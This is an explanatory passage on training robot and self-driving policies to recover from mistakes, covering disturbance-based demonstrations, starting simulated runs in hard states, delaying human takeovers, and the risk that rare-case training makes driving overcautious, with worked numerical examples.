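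Four people used the method to teach a robot to push clutter aside and reach a bottle of mustard. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials, compared with 49% after the same number of ordinary demonstrations. Doubling the strength of the disturbances lowered the success rate to 72%, perhaps because people found the stronger ones hard to correct. With a simulated humanoid, the disturbances reduced the expert's score by only 5% during data collection, while DAgger, which lets the learner act, produced scores more than 80% below the expert's.

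The method records states near the expert's normal path but hardly any distant ones, because the expert keeps correcting the disturbances before they add up. Suppose that every second a random push moves a car sideways, typically by about 10 cm (the standard deviation), and that the driver corrects half of the car's current offset. The offset then has a standard deviation of

10 cm / √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 11.5 cm

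The car will be at least 20 cm off its line for about one second in every 12, which gives plenty of examples of small corrections. It will be half a metre off for only about one second in every 19 hours. It will practically never be 2 metres off, which would put it on the wrong side of the cones, even if the pushes are twice as strong.

A later theoretical paper, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proves that recordings of recoveries near the expert's path can be enough to stop errors from compounding. The proof assumes that the expert can recover from small disturbances and that the copy is already good enough to stay close to the expert's path. The recordings must store the expert's intended actions rather than the disturbed ones, and include some undisturbed drives. Otherwise the copy learns slightly wrong behaviour on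 the normal path.

The two papers differ on how carefully to choose the disturbances. Laskey and colleagues found that noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, led to unsafe policies. The later paper found that this kind of noise worked reliably, sometimes better than *DART*. The results may differ because Laskey and colleagues used the same amount of noise for every robot, which may have been too much for some.

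### Starting in the hard state

Simulated practice can begin in the hard state. In the earlier worked example, one trip in 1,000 reached a hard state, and from there the system's own driving led to a dangerous state 30% of the time. The table shows how often the system would practise each state in 100,000 simulated runs if it always drove alone and its skill didn't change.

| Where the runs start | Visits to the hard state | Visits to the dangerous state |
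|---|---|---|
| All at the start of an ordinary trip | 100 | 30 |
| 10% in the hard state | 10,090 | 3,027 |
| 10% in the hard state, 5% in the dangerous state | 10,085 | about 8,026 |

Starting a tenth of the runs in the hard state gives the system about 100 times as much practice there. These runs also use few steps. If an ordinary trip takes 1,000 steps and a run that starts in the hard state takes 50, they account for only about 0.6% of all steps.

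In *DRARL*, starting practice at the moment of takeover hardly improved the software, because its mistake had usually come earlier. Starting as early as possible wasn't best either. For a late takeover, a developer could therefore start some simulated runs a few seconds before it, to practise prevention, and others just after it, to practise recovery. When people habitually take over early, the system has not yet made a mistake, so the simulation has to continue well past the takeover.

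A system that never succeeds at a hard task gets no useful reward to learn from. Developers can then use a curriculum that begins close to success. A car might start at the last cone, with only a gentle turn remaining, and then start further back each time it becomes reliable. This works only if the developer can put the car in those positions, which is easy in simulation.

Resets are also possible with some physical robots. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a robot that returns itself to the start of the hardest part of a task, such as just before it inserts a pin, so it doesn't spend time on the easy parts. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) describes a method that takes a failure from simulation and slightly shifts the robot and the objects to create more starting positions with the same problem.

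*CRONOS* (2026) found that robots practising without resets sometimes ended up in situations they couldn't recover from, for instance after an object had fallen off the table. They then earned no reward and learned nothing until someone reset the scene. Human help can thus increase useful practice if it comes after the failure instead of before it.

Some developers train a separate recovery policy, used only to get the system out of trouble. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites Leave no Trace, which learns to return a robot to a state from which it can try again. Choosing what the recovery policy should practise on is difficult. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained such policies for simulated walking robots from random bad starting positions. None of these positions had the robot lying face down, but the robots could end up that way once they began learning to walk.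 A developer who places a car at random among the cones could similarly miss the positions that the car's own mistakes lead to.

A test from ordinary starting positions can't show whether recovery training has worked. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested robot policies from positions partway through a task, after something had gone slightly wrong. Success rates differed substantially from those in ordinary tests, and the best policy depended on what had gone wrong and when. Robots may also repeat their mistakes, so *FAR* (2026) steers a robot away from its failed action when it tries again, and trains it on successful recoveries.

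### Loosening supervision step by step

On a real road, the system gets more practice if the human takes over later. Zhong and colleagues tested how well a program could time the takeover. They ran several takeover rules on the same simulated drives, recording alarms without intervening, and examined the drives that ended in a collision. With their own rule, 82% of first alarms came in the last two seconds before the collision, compared with 51% for the strongest alternative. But as a share of all collisions, their rule gave its first alarm in those two seconds only 65% of the time.

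A human driver can't safely wait that long at full speed, since the fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took 1.9 seconds just to take over. Driving slowly gives the human more time. Suppose a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car would travel about 40 metres before stopping from 50 km/h, and about 5 metres from 10 km/h. The supervisor can therefore let the slow car get much closer to the cones before stepping in. But roadworks are easier at 10 km/h, so the car has to practise again at each higher speed.

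The risk of waiting also depends on how good the system already is. In the earlier worked example, humans took over at 95% of 1,000 difficult roadworks, and the system's handling of the rest led to danger 15 times. If the humans took over at only half of the roadworks, that would happen 150 times. But if simulation and closed-course practice first cut the system's failure rate from 30% to 3%, the number would again be 15:

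1,000 × 0.50 × 0.03 = 15

A developer can give a system ten times as much real practice without adding danger if the system's failure rate first falls to a tenth of what it was. The developer has to measure that rate in closed-course trials, because there is too little data from the road. Randomly choosing the roadworks where the supervisor will wait before taking over also lets the system practise on a representative sample, instead of just the easiest ones.

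No published study appears to have tested such a schedule on public roads, so developers have little evidence about how quickly to withdraw help or whether supervisors can wait as instructed without becoming inattentive.

Delaying a takeover on purpose also raises an ethical problem, because it exposes road workers and other drivers, who have not agreed to take part, to a danger that an earlier takeover would have prevented. *World Engine* argues that ethical, legal and social constraints rule out large-scale collection of dangerous driving data. A reasonable compromise would be to wait only where a mistake would do little harm, such as at a closed lane with no workers present, and to practise other situations on closed courses. The law can forbid even careful practice, as California's freeway ban on Waymo does.

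### When rare-case training makes ordinary driving worse

Practising rare dangers can make a system overcautious, because it encounters them far more often in training than in real use. Suppose a car can't reliably tell a hard situation from an ordinary one. If it slows down whenever it is unsure, it loses 1 point on every ordinary trip and gains 100 points in every hard situation. If one trip in 1,000 is hard, slowing down gains only 0.1 points per trip on average, which is less than it loses. But if a tenth of the training runs are hard, it gains 10 points per run, so the car learns to slow down everywhere. If the car learns to tell the two situations apart, it can slow down only in the hard ones.

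In *World Engine*, training on synthetic replays of rare scenes raised the success rate in those scenes from 73.66% to 87.20%, but the car made much less progress and its score in ordinary scenes fell by about three points. A developer who looked only at collisions would have considered this training nearly as good as the full method, which improved ordinary driving.

*CoReVLA* suggests that its model may score lower than some rivals on efficiency and comfort because the human drivers it learned from were cautious. But both scores rose substantially when the model learned from those drivers, so their caution can't have done much harm.

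The usual remedy is to mix ordinary driving into the training data. The Huawei system trained on five million ordinary clips and one million generated ones, and its collisions with moving objects in common situations fell by 13.2%. *RoboCoEvo* uses equal amounts of original demonstrations and new corrections. The right proportion probably depends on the system. A developer can find it by trying several and testing each on ordinary and rare situations.

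*World Engine* adds a penalty for departing from the policy the software had before:

objective = average of [reward − λ × (difference from the old policy)]

A larger λ protects ordinary driving but makes it harder to correct the old policy's mistakes, including any overcautious habits it already had.

These remedies may not be enough when training is repeated. In *World Engine*'s smaller test system, several rounds of practice tended to make the policy unstable. The researchers think the network was too small to absorb new corrections without disturbing what it had already learned. *TakeAD*, by contrast, kept improving for four rounds. A developer who retrains after every batch of takeovers should therefore repeat the ordinary driving tests each time and keep the previous version in case the new one is worse.
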